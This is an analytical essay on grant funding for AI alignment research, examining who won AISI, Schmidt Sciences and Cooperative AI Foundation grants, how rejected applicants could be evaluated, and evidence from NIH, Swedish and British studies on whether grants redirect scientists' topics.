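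In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomes people who are just beginning to explore alignment, including researchers from fields that have never considered it. But applicants had to list their team's five most relevant research outputs, and reviewers judged whether the team had the track record to deliver. When someone asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant expertise and completed work. A well-known economist who is new to alignment can point to twenty years of work in economics, while an equally new recent PhD has little to point to. The call was therefore probably more open to established newcomers than to junior ones.

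AISI also wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and it pays monthly in arrears. A large university can cover salaries until AISI reimburses it, but someone hiring a first postdoc might spend six months of a one-year grant recruiting. AISI told applicants that they could include hiring time in their plans and that it might pay one instalment in advance in exceptional cases, which helps somewhat.

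Reviewers assessed proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. None of these criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant, though applicants had to declare any other funding for the project, and AISI expected the budget to explain why they needed its money. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, addresses this more directly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, its proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right requirement, but any applicant can claim to meet it, and reviewers have little way to check.

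In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants.

### Schmidt Sciences and the joint call

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) covers 27 projects on testing and evaluating large language models. Winners also received computing support from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. Schmidt Sciences held another round later in 2025. One winner, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, received $300,000, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

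Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call was more ambitious, inviting proposals for one- to three-year projects from individuals, teams, universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world. It was most interested in projects costing over $1 million, and it preferred collaborations between several principal investigators and laboratories. Someone who has no laboratory yet would find it hard to lead such a project.

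For these larger projects, Schmidt Sciences also gave priority to work that was demonstrably a primary focus for the lead investigator. This condition should instead disadvantage a professor with three grants who would treat alignment as a sideline, unless she is willing to drop something else. The safeguard is aimed at the right problem, but it is crude because reviewers have to rely on what applicants say about their plans.

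Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10% of the award, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant goes to the research itself, compared with roughly $670,000 at the NIH's overhead rate. The gain per dollar should therefore look larger to Schmidt Sciences. But the university still has to pay for buildings and administration, which a rich university can afford more easily.

The joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, closed on 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. Its smaller tier is for exploratory research and pilot studies, and its larger tier is for more ambitious or collaborative work. Projects in both run for one or two years. Grants can pay for postdocs, PhD students, staff salaries and large equipment. Junior faculty can apply if they show they can achieve the project's goals. Independent researchers can also apply, but if they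 win, they must find a nonprofit to manage the grant.

Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects one year at a time, and later payments depend on progress. If the money stops, the project ends and the postdoc working on it loses their job, though a tenured professor keeps theirs. Schmidt Sciences is willing to pay more of the grant at the start if a university can't hire a postdoc without several years of guaranteed money.

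### Winners by career stage

AISI has published a full list of the Alignment Project's awardees, but a complete count would require looking up each person's post. A partial count can draw on five announcements, one by AISI and four by winners' institutions, which together name 14 investigators on eight of the 60 projects.

We classified people by their job title in the announcement, counting professors and associate professors as established and assistant professors as early-career. This rule defines early-career broadly, because an assistant professor may be many years past the doctorate.

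| Post in the announcement | Investigators |
|---|---|
| Professor | 4 |
| Associate professor | 2 |
| Assistant professor | 1 |
| Rank not given | 7 |

The professors are Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists with named chairs, and Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari of Stanford. Stanford's management science and engineering department (MS&E) also names John Duchi, an associate professor. The other two with a stated rank are Piotr Dworczak, an associate professor at Northwestern, and Alex Smolin, an assistant professor whose award the Toulouse School of Economics reports in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

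Six of the seven people with a stated rank are therefore established, but the other half of the 14 remain unclassified. The 14 are also not a fair sample of all the winners, because AISI chose its examples to illustrate the range of projects, and a university is more likely to publicise a grant to its own professors than a small nonprofit or an independent researcher is to announce one. Established academics won some of the money, but their share can't be estimated from this count.

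Schmidt Sciences' winners are even harder to classify, because its *Awardees* page gives each person's name and programme but not their post. Granted AI, a grant-search service, reproduces a list of 25 Schmidt teams with their institutions, but it also omits ranks. By our count the teams include 37 people, all unclassified, and 16 teams have a single named investigator. The list does show that the money went overwhelmingly to academia, since only two teams have a lead from outside a university or academic institute. Those two leads work for the nonprofits FAR.AI and Atlas Computing.

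Schmidt Sciences named three winners when it announced its first round: Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI; Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member at Carnegie Mellon; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. All three were prominent long before the programme existed, but they may not be typical of the winners, since funders tend to put their best-known winners in press releases.

### Earlier funding and earlier alignment work

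At least five of the 14 named investigators who won Alignment Project funding also had another substantial award. Schmidt Sciences' list of awardees includes Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko, who were funded for AI safety, and Surya Ganguli, whose award came from a general science programme. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang already held research chairs funded through CIFAR, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where they are fellows. The true number is probably higher than five, because ordinary university and government grants do not appear in these sources.

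Van Roy has his own Alignment Project grant and is part of a second project that Duchi leads. AISI allowed this if applicants could show they had the capacity to run both. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. Schmidt Sciences, which backs the Alignment Project, had already supported Bengio's safety research.

These other awards show that some winners could raise money for safety research elsewhere, which makes it less likely that they would have done no such research without AISI's money. They don't show that the new grants displaced other funding. Geiping's Schmidt award and his Alignment Project grant, for example, may pay for different research, and each may have let him hire people he could not otherwise have hired.

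Winners also differed in how much alignment research they had done before. LawZero was already building the system that its grant supports, a "Scientist AI" meant to make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Carnegie Mellon University notes that Kolter had written papers on AI safety before he won his Schmidt grant. Bergemann and Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, and Ganguli and the physicist Eva Silverstein are testing a training method that they hope will be easier to predict. Grants like these two could bring researchers into alignment from other fields. Award announcements do not list winners' earlier alignment papers, so finding out how often this happened would require searching every winner's publications from before the call.

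A count of principal investigators also leaves out the people who will do much of the work. Geiping, Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi share a grant to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that the grant will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years. That buys ten person-years of additional alignment research if all five would otherwise have worked on something else, but less if they were already doing similar work with other funding.

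### What happened to the rejected applicants

We found no mention of an evaluation that follows rejected applicants in the calls, guidance and award announcements from AISI, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation. We searched only those documents, so an outside or unpublished study may exist. AISI requires a final report from each winner and checks it against the agreed outcomes. AISI can learn from this whether the winner did the work, but not whether the work would have happened without the grant.

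AISI already holds most of what an evaluation would need. Every applicant gave a name, an institution, collaborators, a budget and a link to an academic or professional profile. They also listed earlier research, which would provide a baseline. AISI has its reviewers' assessments of each eligible application and, for the shortlisted ones, a full proposal and budget. An evaluator could therefore trace the later publications of more than 800 applicants without asking them for more information.

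An evaluator would learn most by comparing the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants who lost. All 101 had three or four weeks of help from an AISI researcher to improve their proposals, so that help can't explain a later difference between them. The evaluator could use the panel's assessments to compare winners and losers whom reviewers had rated similarly. Regression discontinuity might not work, because each funder in the coalition could apply its own criteria, and there may have been no single cutoff for funding.

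The sample is also small. If output varied as much as in New Zealand's lottery, 101 applicants would give a good chance of detecting only a gain in papers of about 64% or more. However, the evaluator should count alignment papers rather than all papers, since AISI is trying to change what people work on. An economist who had written no alignment papers before the grant and wrote four afterwards would stand out even in a small sample, as long as similar applicants who lost did not do the same. Whoever classifies the papers should not know who won.

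A larger study could compare applicants who made the shortlist with the roughly 700 who missed it. Making the shortlist raised the chance of a grant from zero to 59%. But shortlisted applicants also received expert advice, which may have improved their research whether or not they won, so this comparison could not separate the effect of the grant from that of the advice.

AISI's decision not to repeat the call in 2026 makes an evaluation easier, because the losers can't win the same grant a year later, as many did in the Japanese study. They could still apply to Schmidt Sciences or the joint call. Schmidt Sciences belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition and manages applications for the joint call, so with AISI's agreement it could check which losers won funding from either. Other funders' grants would be harder to trace, but AISI could ask the 41 losing finalists whether their projects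 went ahead and who paid for them.

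## How much alignment research these grants are likely to add

Most studies of grants count all of a winner's papers, but an alignment funder wants papers on alignment. A grant that redirects a professor's work can add several alignment papers while leaving the professor's total almost unchanged.

Let Q be the number of papers a researcher would publish without the grant, and d the number that the grant adds. Let s0 be the share of the researcher's papers that would be about alignment without the grant, and s1 the share with it. Then

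added alignment papers = s1 × (Q + d) − s0 × Q

This can also be written as (s1 − s0) × Q + s1 × d. The first term is redirection, and the second is the alignment share of the extra papers. Because s0 describes what the researcher would have done next, someone who was about to take up alignment anyway has a high s0, even if they have never written a paper on it.

### Three applicants

The paper counts below are close to the NIH results, in which either type of grant added about one paper over five years. The alignment shares are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

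| | Q | d | s0 | s1 | Redirection | Extra papers | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established newcomer to alignment | 14 | 1 | 10% | 25% | 2.10 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| Established alignment researcher | 14 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Postdoc | 4.6 | 0.9 | 30% | 60% | 1.38 | 0.54 | 1.92 |

The newcomer's gain in alignment papers hardly depends on d, the number most grant studies try to estimate. If the grant added no papers in total, the newcomer would still write 2.1 more alignment papers, while the established alignment researcher would add none. Some of the newcomer's added alignment work replaces work in other fields. If the grant adds one paper in total, the newcomer's papers on other topics fall from 12.6 to 11.25, and a funder who valued all research equally would count only the one extra paper.

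The postdoc's lead per dollar depends on what the grants cost. At NIH prices, with $1.7 million for each professor and about $147,000 for a three-year postdoctoral fellowship, the newcomer adds 0.14 alignment papers per $100,000, the alignment researcher 0.05 and the postdoc 1.3. But alignment grants to professors are usually much smaller than that, and a fellowship doesn't cover most research costs. If a professor's grant costs $500,000 and a postdoc's costs $300,000, which is two years at the rate OpenAI offered graduate students, the newcomer adds 0.47 papers per $100,000, the alignment researcher 0.16 and the postdoc 0.64. The postdoc then adds about a third more per dollar than the newcomer, rather than nine times as much. A smaller grant would probably also add fewer papers, which matters most for the alignment researcher, whose whole gain comes from d.

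Modest changes to the shares can reverse this order. If the newcomer's share rose to 31% instead of 25%, the newcomer would match the postdoc per dollar. If it rose only to 15%, the newcomer would add 0.85 papers, about the same as the alignment researcher. The alignment researcher's result is just as sensitive. If a rejection would force a professor who now spends 80% of their effort on alignment to shift toward other topics that have funding, so that s0 is 50%, the grant would add five alignment papers, more than in any of the three cases in the table.

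The grant doesn't redirect any research if the professor only changes what the work is called. Someone who studies how image classifiers fail on unusual inputs can start calling the same kind of paper alignment research once money is available for it. The alignment share of the professor's papers would then rise from 10% to 25% by the professor's own descriptions, but judged by content it might be 25% with or without the grant. In that case, the grant adds 0.25 alignment papers instead of 2.35. An evaluator would therefore have to apply one definition of alignment to papers from before and after the grant, and to the papers of rejected applicants.

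### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on what it costs to move scientists to new topics comes from the NIH. Most of its grants support ideas that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls on topics it chooses. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, compared these calls with scientists' earlier work to see how much money it took to attract scientists whose work was less similar to the topic.

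Scientists valued staying one standard deviation closer to their previous work about as much as a fourfold increase in the NIH funding they could expect. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the equivalent as an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is also a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between that scientist next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An economist who takes up AI alignment moves much further.

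Money had some effect on who applied to the NIH's calls, but a call's similarity to a researcher's earlier work had far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. This suggests that most applicants to an alignment call already worked on something close to it or wanted to move anyway. In the Alignment Project, the average grant was £450,000 and 7.5% of applications succeeded, so an application was worth about £34,000 in expectation, which is little reason to change fields.

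Switching into alignment may be easier than switching topics within biomedicine. Myers attributes the difficulty of switching partly to equipment, since a laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, and partly to specialised knowledge and scientists' own preferences. A machine-learning researcher who moves to alignment can keep the same computers and most of the same skills, and a theorist needs no equipment. Preferences could still be an obstacle for both.

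Myers also found that the NIH's targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Such scientists have a higher Q in the formula, so each percentage point of redirection is worth more. But a higher Q doesn't help an alignment funder if the grant leaves the share unchanged.

Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* proposes "field-shift" grants for established scientists who want to start work in a new area. It argues that the NIH's existing awards for this purpose, at about $40,000, are too small to attract people who often hold millions of dollars in other grants. Winners would also face temporary limits on applying for grants in their old field. These limits would make winners more likely to actually change fields, but would also deter anyone who wants to try alignment without giving up their other work.

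### Do winners move more than rejected applicants?

Myers's main estimates describe who applies. To estimate s1 − s0, we need to know whether winners then change topic more than similar applicants who lost.

Mancuso and Broström (2023) tested this in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, using 21 funding calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research held between 2011 and 2018 on topics such as cybersecurity and energy materials. The foundation received 1,234 applications and funded 152. Mancuso and Broström used software to reduce the titles and abstracts of researchers' papers to 200 topics, and scored how closely each paper resembled the text of the call. They matched applicants with Swedish scientists in the same fields who had not applied, and used difference-in-differences to compare how far each group moved toward the topic of the call over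 the next five years.

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call, in standard deviations (standard error) |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 (0.02) |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 (0.02) |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016 (0.03) |

Applicants moved towards the topic of the call, but winning had no detectable effect on how far they moved compared with rejected applicants. The standard error is small enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.04 standard deviations, or a third of the distance that applicants moved. Winners didn't publish significantly more papers either.

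Mancuso and Broström think the call itself changed what people worked on. Writing a proposal gives applicants new ideas and collaborators, and many can pursue the project later with other money. But the applicants may have been people who already planned to move. Matching on past papers can't reveal such plans, and the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), acknowledges that it has not fully separated the effect of the scheme from selection. Under either explanation, rejected applicants would have done much of the work anyway. For the established newcomer, this would raise s0 to nearly 25% and cut the gain from 2.35 papers to about 0.25.

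There are two reasons not to take the Swedish result quite that far. The 200 topics had to cover most of Swedish science, engineering and medicine, so a move from computer vision to alignment might hardly count as a change of topic. Sweden's rejected applicants could also probably fund similar work through open grants, and that may be harder for someone whose alignment project needs a lot of computing.

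In the Swedish data, senior winners moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to the call than junior winners did, relative to rejected applicants. "Senior" here means above the median number of years since a first paper. Mancuso and Broström report that junior men who won may have moved away from the topic, but this is based on a baseline estimate for a man with almost no publications and no university post, who is not a typical winner. The gap between senior and junior winners is more informative, though it is one of 12 such comparisons and could be due to chance. It is still some evidence against the assumption, used in the table of three applicants, that a postdoc's share would rise by twice as many percentage points as a professor's.

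Other studies compare targeted grants with grants for researchers' own ideas. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British recipients of the two types in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with targeted grants changed topics more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) study of funders in Norway and Switzerland, found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger shifts. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but researchers' work as a whole changed only gradually. A funder that looks only at the papers a grant paid for will therefore tend to overestimate how much the grant changed the recipient's research.

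Myers found that winners of the NIH's targeted grants initially moved further towards the topic than rejected applicants, but according to Mancuso and Broström's summary of that work, the difference faded within about five years. Temporary redirection still produces some alignment papers. If the established newcomer's share rises for only two of the five years, redirection adds 0.84 papers instead of 2.1.

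### Can a larger or longer grant buy more redirection?

If moving is difficult, the obvious remedy is to offer more money. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) used a survey experiment to test how 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions would respond to different amounts. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a randomly chosen size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a randomly chosen length, between two and ten years. They then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

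The most popular choice was to expand ongoing projects (61%), while 33% chose projects less related to their current work. Doubling the size of the grant raised the share expanding ongoing projects by about 1.8 percentage points and lowered the share choosing less related ones by about 1.1, although that drop could be due to chance after allowing for the number of tests. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects may need scarce staff, so a professor can explore a new idea with a small sum but can't easily spend a large one on it.

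Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Doubling the length increased the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Tenured professors keep their jobs if a project fails, while an assistant professor who will soon come up for tenure may need papers however long the grant is. If moving into alignment feels risky, a five-year grant might persuade a tenured professor to do it when a two-year grant would not. Most alignment calls so far have paid for one to three years.

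Only 3.3% of the people contacted for this experiment completed the survey, though Myers and Tham found that respondents closely resembled non-respondents in funding and publications. The grants were hypothetical, and professors could spend them on any topic, whereas an alignment funder can require work on alignment. The results suggest that a funder would have to rely on this requirement, more than on the size of the grant, to redirect professors toward alignment, because realistic changes in size or length moved their choices by only one or two percentage points.

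### From one grant to a whole call

A rough calculation shows how much depends on redirection. Suppose a £27 million call funds 60 people: 30 established newcomers, 20 established alignment researchers and 10 postdocs. This mix is invented, because the career stages of most Alignment Project winners are unknown. With the figures from the table of three applicants, the call adds:

| Redirection of newcomers and postdocs | Alignment papers added in five years | Cost per added paper |
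|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | £930,000 |
| Lasts two years | 60 | £450,000 |
| Lasts five years | 106 | £260,000 |

The Swedish study supports an estimate close to the top row, and the British study supports one closer to the middle row. The bottom row requires every newcomer and postdoc to keep up their new interest for three years after a typical grant ends. That is possible in a growing field, but it would be unusual compared with what these studies found.

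All three rows leave out the rejected applicants. If Mancuso and Broström are right that preparing a proposal changes what people work on, the total effect could be large, because the Alignment Project turned down about 740 applications. If each led to 0.05 additional alignment papers, the total would be 37, more than the winners add in the top row. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* gives some reason to think attention alone can attract researchers. Ten years after a prize, the winning topics had about 40% more papers than similar topics without one, even though a prize pays for no new research by anyone but the winner. Juries may also pick topics that are about to grow, so some of that difference would probably have appeared anyway.

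### Do alignment academics have other money?

In the NIH studies, a grant adds little if a rejected applicant can find other funding. Many established academics probably can. Professors in Myers and Tham's survey had an average of $431,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. These averages cover every field, and a minority of professors with very large budgets pulls them up. Still, several Alignment Project winners had other substantial awards, and rejected applicants can apply to other alignment funders.

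On the other hand, replacement money is probably harder to find now than it was for Jacob and Lefgren's applicants. Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with the former NIH official Michael Lauer, reports that the NIH once funded 60% of applications and now funds about 10%. *Matching Researchers to Funding Calls* (2026) reports that success rates have dropped below 10% in some European calls and have also fallen in China. Most outside funding is also restricted to a particular topic, according to the same paper, so a professor with $1 million for medical imaging can't simply spend it on alignment.

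For an alignment funder, the purpose of the other money therefore matters more than the amount. Consider three professors who would each have a full budget without the grant:

- One would have spent the year on medical imaging with a health funder's money, so any work that the grant moves to alignment is additional from the alignment funder's point of view.
- Another would have won an alignment grant from Schmidt Sciences, so the field gains only the next project on Schmidt Sciences' list.
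- The last already studies alignment with unrestricted university money. If the new grant pays for that work and the university money goes to a different topic, the funder has paid for alignment research and received none that is additional.

An applicant's total funding doesn't distinguish these cases. A large budget for other topics can even be a good sign if the professor intends to move to alignment, because there is a lot of work to redirect.

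Grants to the least well-funded applicants may not add the most alignment research either. A theorist can work on alignment with a salary and some free time, so being turned down for a grant might only delay the work. A postdoc who is turned down may join an AI company and do alignment research there, perhaps with more computing power and fewer publications. In that case, the true s0 is high even though the postdoc had no other grant.

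### Expertise, supervision and students

The formula treats every alignment paper as equally valuable, which favours newcomers, because scientists tend to do less influential work outside their usual areas. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* describes an analysis of more than 25 million papers in which impact fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. Researchers who switched to Covid-19 had a 61% lower "hit rate", a measure of how often papers become highly cited, even though journals were eager for pandemic papers.

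Citations are a poor measure of what a paper contributes to alignment, and some of the citation penalty may reflect readers' unfamiliarity with a newcomer. But if we discount the established newcomer's alignment papers by the same 61%, the 2.35 papers count as about 0.9, close to the alignment researcher's 0.8. Most of the newcomer's advantage therefore depends on how good their alignment papers are. The discount might be smaller for an economist who brings a method that alignment researchers lack.

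Senior scientists may lose less than younger ones by switching areas. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialization went with about 26% more citations per paper, though this reward shrank over a career. Myers's work, however, suggests that it is cheaper to pay younger scientists to enter a new area. Both could be true, because a young scientist may ask for less money to move and also give up more by not specializing.

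Newcomers at the start of their careers also need someone to vouch for them and teach them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who try to change discipline when they start a PhD are less likely to be admitted. This disadvantage was about three-quarters smaller if one of their referees published in the new field, though the evidence is only suggestive, since such referees may choose stronger students. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Funding junior newcomers to alignment may therefore achieve little unless there are enough established alignment researchers to supervise them.

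The case for funding people who already lead alignment groups is strong, even though they do worst in the table of three applicants. The table counts only their own papers, but a grant to a senior researcher mostly pays other people. If a grant pays for two postdocs for two years, and one of them would otherwise have worked on a different topic, it adds two person-years of alignment research. If that postdoc writes one paper a year without the professor, the gain rises from 0.8 papers to 2.8. If both postdocs would have found alignment jobs elsewhere, the gain stays at 0.8.

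The professors in Myers and Tham's survey planned to spend more on other people's salaries than on anything else. As grants got larger, they planned to spend a slightly smaller share on staff and a larger share on their own salary and training. The survey recorded only whether they would spend none, some or a lot on each item, so these shares are approximate. Still, they suggest that a funder who wants to train students should say so in the terms of the grant.

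A professor who is new to alignment can also train students, but may still be learning the subject while supervising the first ones. A newcomer established in another field and an established alignment researcher might do better together, since the newcomer would bring people and methods and the alignment researcher would know which problems are still open. None of the studies of redirection tested grants of this kind.

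### How far older estimates carry over

Most of the estimates of d come from grants awarded between 1980 and 2018, largely in medicine, biology and economics. AI now does a growing share of research, including research on AI itself, and this affects every quantity in the formula.

If AI doubled everyone's output, with or without a grant, both Q and d would double. The three applicants would then add 4.7, 1.6 and 3.8 alignment papers, and their order would stay the same. But AI probably won't help everyone equally. A postdoc who can use AI agents to write code and run experiments needs fewer staff, which removes part of a professor's advantage. Experience may become more valuable, though, if the slowest step becomes deciding which questions matter and checking whether results are correct. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger among grant applicants.

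An R01 in the 1990s paid mainly for people and laboratory supplies, while an alignment grant may pay for computing and access to AI models. If output increasingly depends on how much AI a researcher can afford to use, a grant could add more papers than the older studies suggest, especially for researchers whose universities don't provide AI access. A researcher who gets free access from an AI company would gain less.

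Rapid AI progress also weakens arguments that rely on long careers. In the earlier example, five researchers whom grants kept in the field wrote 50 papers in five years and 300 in thirty. If AI takes over most of this work after ten years, only the first 100 count. The benefits of training PhD students also shrink, because a student who starts now will take several years to finish. Shorter horizons favour people who can begin useful work immediately. This is often an established researcher with a team, but it could equally be a postdoc who already works on alignment and only needs a salary.

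Differences between individuals also add uncertainty. Bertolotti and colleagues note that the average return to investment in science appears substantial, but that researchers have struggled to estimate how the return on extra money varies between scientists. Even if AI had changed nothing, an average for biologists in the 1990s would be a weak guide to how much a grant would add to a particular alignment applicant's research.

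The estimates of redirection may be even more out of date than the estimates of d. The need for specialised knowledge was one of the main obstacles to changing topic, and AI can now help a newcomer read a literature, learn its methods and write the first experiments. Moving into alignment should therefore be easier than a comparable move was for the biomedical scientists Myers studied. But rejected applicants can use the same tools, so s0 may rise along with s1. More people would then enter alignment, but each grant would cause less of the increase.
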